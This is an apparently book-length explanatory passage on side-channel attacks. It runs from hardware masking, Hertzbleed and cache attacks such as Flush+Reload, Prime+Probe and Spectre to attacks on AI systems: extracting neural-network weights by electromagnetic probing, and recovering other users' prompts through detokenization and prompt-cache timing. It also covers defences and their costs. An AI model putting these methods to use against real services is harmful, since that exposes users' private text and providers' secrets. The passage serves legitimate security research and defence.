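Each further share multiplies the number of traces by 4(s/D)². If the noise is ten times the signal, the attacker needs about 100 traces without masking, 40,000 with two shares and 16 million with three. Lecture slides from UCLouvain therefore call masking "noise amplification". Chari, Jutla, Rao and Rohatgi proved in 1999 that the number of measurements must grow at least exponentially with the number of shares, provided that each share leaks separately and with enough noise. If there is hardly any noise, the attacker can read every share from a single trace and XOR them, so masking adds very little protection.

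Calculating with shares is harder than creating them. The chip can XOR a masked value with a key byte by XORing the key byte into one share, but the S-box also needs AND operations, which mix shares. If a is split into a₁ and a₂, and b into b₁ and b₂, then a AND b is the XOR of four products: a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. Combining these products in some orders leaks information. For example, a₁b₂ XOR a₂b₁ is always 0 when a and b are both 0, so the chip must XOR a fresh random bit into one of the products before combining them.

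In 2003, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner generalized this method by showing how to convert any circuit into one where an attacker who reads up to t wires learns nothing about the secret. The number of products grows with the square of the number of shares, so the size of the circuit grows roughly with t². This favors the defender if the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with t.

Masking depends on each share leaking independently, which often isn't true on real chips. Suppose a processor holds one share, r, in a register and then overwrites it with the other, x XOR r. The power used depends on the bits that change, which are the 1s in r XOR (x XOR r). The two copies of r cancel and leave x, so the attacker can use the ordinary attack as though there were no masking. A programmer may not notice, since the compiler usually decides which values go in the same register. In a hardware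 circuit, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may flip briefly before settling, and those flips can depend on several shares at once. Currents in neighbouring wires can also affect each other. A masked chip's leakage therefore needs to be measured, even if the masking scheme has been proved secure.

### Hertzbleed

Many processors have built-in power meters that software can read, and researchers have used them to recover RSA and AES keys without a probe. Manufacturers can stop this by restricting access to the meters. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker doesn't need to measure power on Intel and AMD processors, because the processor converts differences in power into differences in running time.

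Frequency scaling turns differences in power use into differences in running time. A processor under heavy load lowers its clock speed to stay within a power limit, so a calculation that needs more power runs more slowly. Wang and colleagues first compared two workloads on an Intel processor with a 65-watt limit. When the workload used only whole-number arithmetic, the processor settled at 4.0 to 4.1 GHz. When it also used floating-point arithmetic, which takes more power, the processor settled at 3.9 to 4.0 GHz.

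They then ran the same instruction repeatedly and changed only its data. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and spent more time at the lower speed when the data contained more 1s. Constant-time code takes the same number of clock cycles whatever the secret, but it doesn't control how long each cycle lasts.

The clock speed responds to power use over millions of cycles, so a single operation on one key bit has no measurable effect. The researchers overcame this in an attack on SIKE, a post-quantum scheme like Kyber. They constructed messages that, depending on one bit of the key, caused the calculation to produce a zero and then continue with zeros until it finished. Thousands of operations on zeros take less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. By timing replies across a network, they recovered the full key from Cloudflare's SIKE software in 36 hours and from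 Microsoft's in 89.

Both companies changed their software. Mathematicians broke SIKE itself later that summer, so this attack no longer matters, but the hardware behaviour remains. According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, Intel's advisory lists all its processors as affected. Intel and AMD planned no patch and advised cryptographic software developers to protect their code. An attacker still needs a calculation in which one secret bit affects the power for milliseconds, which is much harder to find than a variable-time instruction.

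### Recovering a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Language models are neural networks, as are the smaller programs that recognise images in cameras and cars. A company that sells a camera or car containing such a program may want to keep the weights secret, but the buyer can put a probe against the chip.

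Almost the same attack can recover the weights of a neural network. The attacker knows the inputs, guesses a weight, predicts the running total in a register, counts the 1 bits in that total and checks whether the count correlates with the measured power use. Attackers often measure electromagnetic radiation instead of power, because a small probe can pick up the changing currents in one part of the chip. Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek used this approach in 2019 to recover the weights and layer structure of small networks. Others have since extended it to more powerful hardware, including graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks.

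A GPU performs many calculations at once, and most of them are noise to an attacker looking for one weight. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used some of this parallel work. The GPU in their Nvidia Jetson board multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs simultaneously, so they predicted the sum of all 16 changes instead of one. The network had two layers and stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number, so each weight had 256 possible values, as an AES key byte does. They set the other inputs to zero so that each total depended on a single weight.

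The researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. They report the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack by several of the same researchers, needed millions. By combining three moments in each trace, as an attacker does against masking, they recovered one weight from about 10,000 traces.

Horvath and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a desktop graphics card, with an antenna a metre away behind glass. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated. Individual weights were much harder to recover. The researchers assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and searched 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one of the weights they tested, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They do not consider this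 attack practical yet, and say metal shielding would stop it at that distance.

These attacks cover a handful of weights or a first layer, but a useful network has many layers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker with noise-free measurements trying to recover whole networks. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

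Rounding is part of the difficulty. The network stored numbers in a 16-bit format that, between 8 and 16, can represent only values about 0.008 apart. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which weight produced the product. A network also has no equivalent of the S-box to turn a small difference between two guesses into a large one. The attack needs varied inputs to separate the candidates, but deeper layers tend to receive less varied ones because the network reduces many different images to a few categories. Networks that use whole numbers, like the one in *Kraken*, may be easier targets, but Qaiss and colleagues did not test them.

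But a thief doesn't need exact weights, because a network with slightly wrong weights may work as well as the original, whereas a key with one wrong bit is useless. With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues obtained a copy of the eight-layer network that matched its 84 per cent accuracy. An 11-layer network took 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers. They concluded that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth.

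Realistic noise made the results far worse. The researchers estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements and applied it to a trained image classifier. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 34 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2 per cent of the second's. Much of that failure comes from the measurements, since by Mangard's rule, recovering an AES key byte at that noise level would also take about 10 million traces. Better probes would help, but they would not remove the problems that appeared without noise. Qaiss and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to work on models as large as GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 96 layers.

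## Processor caches that reveal another program's activity

Fetching a number from main memory takes far longer than calculating with it. To avoid this delay, a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a much smaller and faster memory on the same chip. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, report that a read from the fastest cache takes about 0.3 nanoseconds and a read from main memory takes 50 to 150 nanoseconds.

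The cache holds data in lines, usually of 64 bytes. When a program reads even one byte, the processor copies the whole line into the cache, where it stays until other data displaces it. Most processors have several cores, each of which can run a different program. Each core has its own small caches, and all the cores typically share one large cache.

Access control still protects cached data, so a program can't read another program's data from the cache. But it can time its own reads, and those times depend on which cache lines other programs have used. The page-fault demonstration on Multics relied on the same effect between main memory and disk.

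### Flush+Reload

Programs often share main memory as well as the cache. If two programs use the same library, the operating system usually keeps one copy of the library's code and lets both programs read it. Some computers that run several virtual machines also search for identical pages of memory and merge them. The hardware stops either program from changing a shared page, and the code on it is rarely secret.

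Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, showed that a spy program can nevertheless find out when another program uses a particular line of shared code:

1. The spy flushes the line with clflush, an instruction that removes it from every cache on the chip.
2. It waits briefly.
3. It reloads the line and times the read. A fast read means that the other program has used the line since the flush, which brought it back into the cache. A slow read means that it probably has not.

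On one test computer, a read from the fastest cache took 44 processor cycles, including measurement overhead, and over 98 per cent of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290. Yarom and Falkner treated any read under 120 cycles as a sign that the other program had loaded the data into the cache. The gap is so wide that the spy can usually rely on one read instead of averaging many. The spy also times only its own read, whereas Brumley and Boneh had to time a whole decryption and a network connection.

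The victim was GnuPG 1.4.13, an encryption program, signing with a 2,048-bit RSA key. GnuPG used square-and-multiply, squaring before multiplying. For each 1 in the exponent, it squared, took the remainder, multiplied and took the remainder again, while for each 0 it only squared and took the remainder. The spy program watched one cache line of code from each of the square, multiply and remainder routines, checking all three every 2,500 cycles. The order in which GnuPG used the routines revealed the exponent.

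From a single signature, Yarom and Falkner recovered on average 98.7 per cent of the exponent's bits when both programs ran under one operating system, and 96.7 per cent when they ran in separate virtual machines. The worst cases were 95 and 90 per cent. Most losses occurred when other system activity interrupted the spy program. A gap of about ten checks could hide either one 1 or two 0s, so the attacker could lose track of his position in the exponent. But the gaps fell in different places each time. When Yarom and Falkner combined random pairs of signatures from their noisiest set-up, at most one wrong bit remained, and they concluded that two signatures are enough to recover the key.

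Blinding would not have prevented the attack, which works without knowing the number GnuPG is processing. The spy program and GnuPG must run on the same physical processor. The test computers were otherwise idle, and the spy program could not have distinguished between several copies of GnuPG running at once.

GnuPG's developers responded by making the program multiply for every bit of the exponent. Yarom and Falkner thought this stopped Flush+Reload but probably left GnuPG vulnerable to an older method, because the data GnuPG read still depended on the exponent.

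### Prime+Probe

That older method comes from *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (Osvik, Shamir and Tromer, 2006). It relies on competition for cache space and needs no shared memory. A cache consists of sets, each with room for a few lines, often eight. The address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. The spy primes a set by filling it with its own data, lets the victim run, and then probes the set by reading its own data again. If the victim has used an address that belongs to the set, the victim's data has displaced some of the spy's, and the read is slower.

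The spy accesses only its own memory, but it learns less than with Flush+Reload. It can tell only that the victim used one of the many addresses that map to the set.

This was enough to reveal information about AES keys. Fast software versions of the cipher combine the S-box with later steps in tables of 256 four-byte entries, so a 64-byte cache line holds 16 entries. In the first round, the program looks up entry p XOR k for each input byte p and its corresponding key byte k. If k is 87 and p is 12, the program reads entry 91, which is in the line that holds entries 80 to 95. An attacker who knows p and could see that this lookup used that line would learn that k is between 80 and 95, which gives four of its eight bits.

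In practice, one encryption reads each of the main tables 36 times and uses most of their lines, so an unused line is more informative than a used one. It rules out every value of k that would have required it. Under ideal measurement, the line that a wrong guess would require stays unused in about one encryption in ten, so a few dozen suitable observations identify the right group of 16 values. Repeating this for every key byte gives 64 of the 128 bits. Lookups in the second round depend on combinations of key bytes and reveal the rest.

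Tromer and colleagues recovered a full key from OpenSSL after 300 encryptions on one processor and 16,000 on another. They also attacked an encrypted disk on Linux. A user with permission to write to a single file could recover the key to the whole disk with 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds, followed by three seconds of analysis. The disk used a simpler encryption mode than experts recommend, which made the attack easier.

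### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors save time by starting work before it is clear whether the program needs it. If the next step depends on a number that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts that step and starts it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor cancels the results. Two attacks published in January 2018 showed that cancelled work leaves a trace in the cache, although designers had assumed that it did not affect security.

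Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, used the cache to read the memory of the kernel, the part of the operating system with access to everything. Systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address map for speed, but marked it off limits. On vulnerable Intel processors, a program that tried to read a forbidden byte got an error, but the byte could reach the program's next few instructions before the error took effect. The attacker wrote those instructions to use the byte's value to choose one of 256 pages in the program's own memory and read from it. The processor then cancelled the instructions' results, but the data from the chosen page stayed in the cache. The attacker then timed a read from each page. The cached page was the fastest to read, and its number was the secret byte. Because timing 256 reads per byte is slow, Lipp and colleagues also wrote a version that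 leaks one bit at a time, with one timed read per bit. They reported speeds of up to 503 kilobytes per second.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that needs no forbidden read. The target program receives a number x and checks that x is within the length of a list before looking up item x. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then sends one that is far too large. Acting on this prediction, the processor reads past the end of the list and uses the value it finds to choose another address to read. It soon cancels this work, but by then the data at the second address is in the cache.

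In Meltdown, the hardware's permission check fails, but the processor acts on the failure too late. In Spectre, the hardware check succeeds because the victim program is allowed to read all of its own memory, and the processor temporarily skips a separate check that the programmer wrote.

This difference explains why one fix does not stop both attacks. Operating system developers countered Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from each program's address map. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that the processor must then switch maps whenever a program calls the kernel and again when the call returns. Removing the kernel's memory does not stop Spectre, because a program's own memory has to stay in its map. Kocher and colleagues found Spectre on Intel, AMD and Arm processors and thought a sound solution would require new processor designs.

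Meltdown is only partly a side-channel attack. The attacker's own program encodes the secret in the cache and reads it out, so Lipp and colleagues describe this transfer as a covert channel. The processor also briefly breaks the access rule internally and relies on cancelling the instructions to undo their effects.

### Text from a language model on the same computer

Some people run language models on their own computers so that private text never leaves the machine. The model produces each token as a number, and the software uses that number to look up a text fragment in a table before displaying the fragment. This step, called detokenization, usually runs on the main processor even when a graphics card runs the model. The address the software reads depends on the token, just as the address read in an AES table depends on the key.

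Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attacked this lookup with both cache methods. Their spy program had no special privileges and ran on the same core as the model's software. Many processors let two programs run on one core at once, a feature that Intel calls Hyper-Threading. The spy program used Flush+Reload on the shared library code to detect when a lookup was about to happen, then Prime+Probe to see which of the core's 64 cache sets the lookup touched. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, Flush+Reload detected 97.66 per cent of them with no false alarms.

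Sixty-four sets are too few to identify a token, because each set corresponds to many tokens. Of the two models tested, Phi-3-mini has about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 500 per set, and Llama-3 has four times as many. A program trained to name the token from one measurement was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups, gave each group a symbol, and trained another language model to translate strings of symbols into English. This model can often identify the right token because most of the 500 candidates make no sense after the preceding words.

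To learn which measurements belong to which tokens, the attacker first has to send his own requests to the same running copy of the model. In one set-up, 250 requests designed for the purpose took about six minutes. About 7,650 ordinary-looking questions worked nearly as well but took three hours. Restarting the software changes the memory layout, so he has to begin again.

Weiss and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. The table gives the percentage classified as matching for answers from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. An opening is the first 32 tokens.

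| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings, main experiments | 55–62 | 26–45 |
| Full answers, main experiments | 84–87 | 57–75 |
| Openings, newer Intel processor | 38 | 32 |
| Openings, live test | 30 | not tested |

These percentages probably overstate how much an attacker would learn. The judge accepted a reconstruction about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original said that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share symptoms. It also accepted a sentence in which "weight loss strategies" had become "weight loss surgery". A stricter test required a score of at least 0.9 for similarity in meaning. At best, 45 per cent of UltraChat openings and 58 per cent of full answers passed.

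The main experiments were also easier than a real attack. The researchers recorded the cache activity for each token separately and then matched the recordings to existing texts. They recorded a model while it was answering only in the live test, on a personal assistant program called OpenClaw. The comparable figure from the main experiments was 62 per cent, about twice that of the live test.

*Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) showed that information about images can leak in a similar way from local models that divide each picture into patches according to its shape. A square picture might produce five patches and a tall one three. Square pictures took about 2.3 times as long to process as tall or wide ones, so running time alone separated the two groups without error. Where the system let ordinary programs read the processor's performance counters, the number of cache misses also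 helped distinguish dense pictures, such as X-rays, from pages of text. The pictures were synthetic, and the leak of content was weaker on a processor with a larger cache.

### What the defences cost

Systems can stop Flush+Reload by no longer sharing pages between programs, but they would then have to store many copies of the same code. Yarom and Falkner thought the extra memory made this unrealistic for a whole operating system, but they recommended that cloud companies stop merging pages between different customers' virtual machines. Neither measure affects Prime+Probe.

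Partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, so that programs can't displace each other's data. Each program then has less cache and waits for main memory more often. An operating system can partition some caches by choosing which memory pages each program gets, but this fails for the smallest cache on common Intel processors. That cache has 64 sets and 64-byte lines, so a single 4,096-byte page covers every set. The alternative is to clear the cache at every switch between programs and to stop two programs from running on one core at the same time. Switching off Hyper-Threading or its equivalent would block the attack by Weiss and colleagues, but they cite a performance loss of 25 to 35 per cent from doing so. Most consumer computers have the feature on by default.

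The second rule of constant-time code, that memory accesses must not depend on secrets, removes the signal that cache attacks measure. A program can follow it by reading every cache line of a table at each lookup and keeping only the entry it needs. For the AES tables that Tromer and colleagues attacked, that means 16 reads instead of one. Computing the entries with logical operations instead of looking them up made AES more than ten times slower, unless the program encrypted many blocks in parallel. Many processors now have AES instructions that need no tables in memory, so this problem has largely disappeared for AES.

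Other software has not had the same attention. In 2014, Yarom and Falkner warned that Flush+Reload could also take secrets from non-cryptographic programs, for which they considered constant-time code an unreasonable burden. Attacks on language models have since shown that they were right. According to Weiss and colleagues, Adiletta and Sunar used Flush+Reload in 2025 to recover tokens from a local model, including parts of API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. Their attack worked only with an unusual memory setting. The 2026 attack, which uses two cache methods that had been public for over a decade, needs no such setting. It still worked on a 13th-generation Intel chip, though less accurately.

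For detokenization, secret-independent access might add little delay. If each table entry takes 32 bytes, Phi-3-mini's table is about one megabyte, which a processor reading ten gigabytes per second can read in a tenth of a millisecond. Local models typically take 10 to 30 milliseconds to produce a token, so reading the whole table for each token would slow them by about 1 per cent or less. The code that copies and displays the text would also need secret-independent access, because its memory accesses can depend on the token too.

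## Prompt caches that reveal another user's prompt

A language-model service processes the whole prompt first, then produces the answer one token at a time. While processing the prompt, the model calculates two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again whenever it processes a later token. They depend only on that token and the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same, so a service that stored them from the first prompt, in what is called a prompt cache, can skip most of the work on the second.

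Many prompts begin with the same text. A company's chatbot puts the same instructions before every customer's question, and each new message in a conversation goes to the model with all the earlier ones. Providers give customers part of the saving from caching this text. OpenAI gave a 90 per cent discount on cached tokens for its GPT-5 models, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

Caching also shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this delay on a seven-billion-parameter model. When a prompt's first 2,119 tokens matched those of an earlier prompt, the first token arrived in 32.8 milliseconds with the cache and 149.6 milliseconds without it.

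### Testing a guess

If all customers share one cache, anyone can use that timing difference to test a guess about another customer's prompt. The attacker sends a prompt that begins with the guess and times the first token. A fast reply means somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. As in Flush+Reload, the attacker times only his own request.

A match must start at the first token of the prompt, and *Prefix Sharing Is a Sorting Problem* (2026) explains that it ends at the first token that differs. An attacker can therefore extend a correct guess piece by piece. Suppose he knows everything in a bank's prompt up to an eight-digit account number. Guessing the whole number at once could take 100 million attempts. But if the service matches single tokens and the model reads each digit as a token, he can try the ten possible first digits, keep the one that gives the longer match,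 and move on to the second. Finding all eight digits this way takes at most 80 guesses.

The signal for each step is weak, however. In Addagada's measurements, each matching token saved about 0.055 milliseconds on average, which network noise easily hides. The attacker can't repeat a guess and average the results, because the first request leaves its own copy in the cache and the second will match that copy. He has to wait for it to disappear or push it out with other requests, and the victim's copy may disappear too.

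Some services match prompts in larger pieces. *Fairway* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it matches too. An attacker who knows nothing about the next block must guess all 16 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities.

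But this protects only text that is hard to guess. Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template, so the attacker may already know everything in the block except the account number. He then has at most 100 million values to try, whatever the block size, and he can check any particular number with a single request. With a list of account numbers, he could find out which customers the bank had recently dealt with, without recovering any unknown text.

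### PromptPeek and the order of replies

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reported that timing could reveal other users' prompts and the confidential instructions that developers put before those prompts. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack on programs that share keys and values between users. They applied it in three scenarios that differed in how much the attacker knew beforehand.

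*KeyPooling* (2026) describes PromptPeek as exploiting the order in which a server handles requests. SGLang, another open-source program, can first serve the waiting request that has the longest cached beginning. An attacker who sends a batch of guesses together can see which reply comes back first. One more matching token may save too little time to measure, but it is enough to move a request up the queue.

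The researchers ran PromptPeek on a server they controlled. Addagada gives its success rate on SGLang as 99 to 100 per cent. That figure is uncertain because he describes PromptPeek as an attack that compares patterns of response times, which doesn't fit the account in *KeyPooling*.

Yan and Zhang (2026) compare three published attacks more directly in *Mirage* by running them against their own servers with no defence switched on. The table shows the percentage of targets that each attack recovered with up to 10,000 guesses.

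| Target and signal | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a private detail, from response time | 6.2 | 33.4 | 92.4 |
| A name and a medical condition, from response time | 0.0 | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| A sensitive token, from the order of replies | 67.6 | 81.8 | 68.8 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A larger model takes longer to process each token, so a match saves more time and the first two attacks work better on it. The third attack works on all three models because it depends on the queue. The first two attacks had limited sets of candidates (467 tokens for one, 500 names and 500 conditions for the other), so their rates don't apply to unrestricted text.

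### Tests on commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies share caches between customers. It compared response times for prompts that should match something in the cache with times for prompts that should not, and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. It found that seven providers, including OpenAI, each shared a cache among all its users.

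Their measurements also gave evidence about the unpublished design of OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that programs can compare meanings. A service can reuse its calculations for the beginning of a prompt only if the calculations for each token ignore the tokens that follow, as they do in only some designs. Evidence of caching therefore suggested that the model was a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most chatbots.

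Most providers have since separated their customers' caches, according to Fahey. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) report in *CacheSolidarity* that OpenAI now keeps a separate cache for each organisation, and that Anthropic keeps one for each workspace within an organisation.

Fahey tested whether this separation still holds when customers use a gateway, a company that offers many providers' models through one API. He chose OpenRouter, which normally logs in to each provider with its own credentials, so all of its customers look like one organisation to the provider.

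Fahey ran the tests between 12 November and 8 December 2025 on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 4,096 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 letters, and Fahey compared its time to first token with the time for a completely new prompt. He collected 250 such pairs for each arrangement, alternating the two kinds of request to guard against drift. Following Gu and colleagues, he counted a timing difference as evidence only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

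When the two accounts contacted the providers directly, Fahey detected no sharing. Through OpenRouter, he found some at all three:

- At Fireworks, prompts with a matching beginning took 386 milliseconds on average and new ones 428. The probability of so clear a difference by chance was about 4 in 10¹⁵.
- At Groq, the times were inconclusive, but the API also reports how many tokens came from the cache. Every reply that gave a count showed a match with the other account's prompt.
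- At OpenAI, 4.8 per cent of replies reported such a match. Fahey had set 50 per cent as his threshold for this kind of evidence, so by his own rule the result doesn't count. But two accounts are very unlikely to produce the same 3,891 random letters by accident, so even a few matches suggest that they shared a cache.

The cached-token count resembles the bill in Lampson's example. The provider has a good reason to disclose it, since cached tokens cost less, but an attacker can use it to learn whether a prompt was cached without measuring response times.

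Cache sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials to OpenRouter. Fahey first reported the problem to the company in November 2025. It acknowledged the report, but he mentions no fix. His tests show that the yes-or-no signal exists on live services, but he did not try to reconstruct anyone's prompt, so the tests don't measure how much text an attacker could recover with it.

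*KeyPooling* later studied other gateway arrangements. According to Promptfoo, a company that keeps a database of attacks on language models, the paper found cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations that deliberately pooled them. vLLM and SGLang can already keep users apart, and *KeyPooling* argues that gateways now need to pass each customer's identity along with the request.

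### When the leak is usable

Pennas and colleagues used their own servers to measure what makes cached and uncached prompts easy to tell apart. The difference in response time grew with the length of the shared beginning and the size of the model, and was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. A faster graphics card reduced the difference because it processed uncached prompts more quickly.

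The timing difference also depended on load. When requests arrived once a second, response times for cached and uncached prompts were clearly separate for all but the smallest model. As requests became more frequent, each waited longer in the queue, and eventually cached prompts took about as long as uncached ones. Heavy load probably doesn't stop an attack based on the order of replies, which needs a queue to work.

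Network delays and other variation add more noise on a live service. In one of Fahey's direct tests at Groq, prompts that matched the cache took 766 milliseconds on average, while new ones took 460. The token counts confirmed that the cache was working, so an attacker relying on average times would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The attacker also has to send the right guess while the victim's entry is still in the cache. Providers keep entries for a few minutes to 30 days. To estimate how guessable private details are, Pennas and colleagues blanked them out in prompts from four public collections and asked the language model BERT to fill the gaps. It recovered between 23 and 53 per cent of them, depending on the collection. Its first attempt succeeded for about 3 per cent of prompts on average. The simulation assumed that the attacker could always recognise a correct guess, so a real attack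 would probably recover less.

### Separate caches

The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate cache, as partitioning does for programs on a processor. vLLM finds stored blocks by a label calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's label. Adding a secret value for each user to the first calculation changes that label and every later one, so one user's prompts can never match blocks stored for another. This option is off by default in vLLM.

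Separating users' caches slows the server more when different users often send prompts with the same beginnings. If users repeat only their own prompts, separation causes almost no slowdown. Yan and Zhang simulated 500 users sending public prompts and found that separate caches increased the median time to first token by 44 to 46 per cent on DeepSeek-14B. In another test, the server could handle only about 14 requests a second with separate caches, and about 1.6 times as many with a shared one.

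Addagada proposes adding the secret value only from the first block that contains private information, so that everyone could share a public opening. For a prompt with 2,000 public tokens and 119 private ones, he calculates that this would keep about 93 per cent of the time saved by full sharing. He did not measure this arrangement on a server, and he tested his wider defence only in simulation.

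### Selective sharing

Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which restricts sharing based on how people use the cache. It records who created each block. When a second user's prompt matches part of someone else's, the system marks the last block they have in common. Other users can still reuse the prompt up to that point, but not the original user's text after it. In the bank example, everyone can reuse the template, but an attacker whose first guess is wrong can't test a second account number against the cache.

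The attacker's first guess can still succeed, because the system has not yet detected two users sharing the template. The system also does not protect a secret in the first block. Pennas and colleagues estimated that it protects 96.1 per cent of prompts containing private details. Their version of SafeKV, an earlier system that uses rules and language models to identify sensitive text, protected 97.0 per cent. SafeKV missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", and its language-model check could take seconds.

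In tests of several patterns of use on the researchers' servers, CacheSolidarity's time to first token was within 5 to 10 per cent of the time with unrestricted sharing, and up to 30 per cent shorter than with separate caches. Pennas and colleagues still recommend separate caches for anyone who needs complete protection.

### Added delay

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's system, lets users share the cache but hides the time it saves. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. The first continuation gets a reply at normal speed. If a second follows soon after, the system delays the reply so that it takes about as long as a slow uncached request. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, since releasing them in a burst would reveal that the first token had been held back. It also returns the replies to simultaneous guesses in random order, which blocks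 attacks based on the queue.

The graphics card can work on other requests during the delay. On Llama-3-8B, a legitimate first request took 150 milliseconds with Mirage and 149 without it. A request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. None of the three attacks recovered more than 0.4 per cent of its targets.

Yan and Zhang also prove a lower limit on the number of requests an attacker needs. If the secret holds H bits and the attacker gets N guesses without delay, recovering it with near certainty takes at least

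N + (H − N)/δ

requests. Here δ measures how well the best possible test could distinguish cached from uncached prompts after the delay, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. The formula counts each undelayed guess as revealing at most one bit, although the exact response time could reveal more.

The proof depends on three assumptions. First, the system counts all the guesses against the same sensitive beginning and has started delaying replies. Second, once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, he can learn nothing more about the cache from the gaps between later tokens. Third, δ is small, which Yan and Zhang checked by experiment.

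Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to tell cached from uncached prompts. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and from this they estimated δ at about 0.06. An eight-digit account number holds 26.6 bits, so with one free guess the formula gives a minimum of about 430 requests. Another of their classifiers, which used the gaps between tokens, scored 0.63 on DeepSeek-14B. The same arithmetic then gives a δ of 0.26 and a minimum of about 100 requests. The formula is proved, but the value of δ is only an estimate, and they acknowledge that a stronger test could find a larger difference still.

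The value of N is also uncertain. Mirage keeps a separate count for each registered user, so an attacker with many accounts would presumably get an extra guess from each. The counts also fade over time, so an attacker could wait between guesses. Yan and Zhang expect the victim's entry to leave the cache before a patient attacker can make enough guesses, but this is less likely where entries last for days.

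### Caches that match more than beginnings

An ordinary prompt cache requires the whole beginning of a prompt to match, so a private opening prevents an outsider from matching anything after it. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) examines newer systems that reuse stored passages from documents wherever they occur in a prompt, which lets an outsider match those passages even when the opening is private.

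Semantic caches return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The system then doesn't have to run the model, which saved 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests. With no defence, their simulated attacker identified which of ten medical topics someone had asked about in at least 96 per cent of trials. A version of Mirage reduced this to between 4 and 13 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Adding a secret value to the labels doesn't help here because the cache compares meanings, so the operator has to keep each user's stored questions separate.

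## Encrypted traffic that reveals the subject of a conversation

Browsers and chatbot apps encrypt their messages with TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections. An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can copy the encrypted packets but can't read the messages inside. The observer can still see how many packets there are and the length, timing and direction of each. Inferring secrets from this information is called traffic analysis.

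A message's length remains visible after encryption because most TLS connections now use ciphers that add a constant number of bytes to each message, so an encrypted "yes" is one byte longer than an encrypted "no".

### Keystrokes and websites

In 2001, Song, Wagner and Tian applied traffic analysis to SSH, a program for working on a remote computer. SSH sent each keystroke in its own packet, so the gaps between packets revealed the timing of the user's typing. Some pairs of letters take longer to type than others, so the timing narrows down the possible passwords. In 2010, Chen and colleagues found similar leaks in web applications, where the size of each reply depended on what the user had just typed or clicked.

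Website fingerprinting uses the traffic from loading a whole page. The attacker visits a list of websites, records the traffic from each, and trains a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to recognise the patterns. The attacker can then identify which site a victim is visiting, even when the victim uses Tor, a network meant to hide this.

Many laboratory tests assume a closed world, in which the victim visits only sites on the attacker's list. Real users mostly visit other sites, and if a classifier mistakes even a small share of those visits for visits to listed sites, its false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) measures how many alarms are correct when irrelevant visits outnumber relevant ones by ten to one. The ratio could be thousands to one when the attacker is looking for a rare subject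 of conversation.

### Reading an answer from the lengths of its tokens

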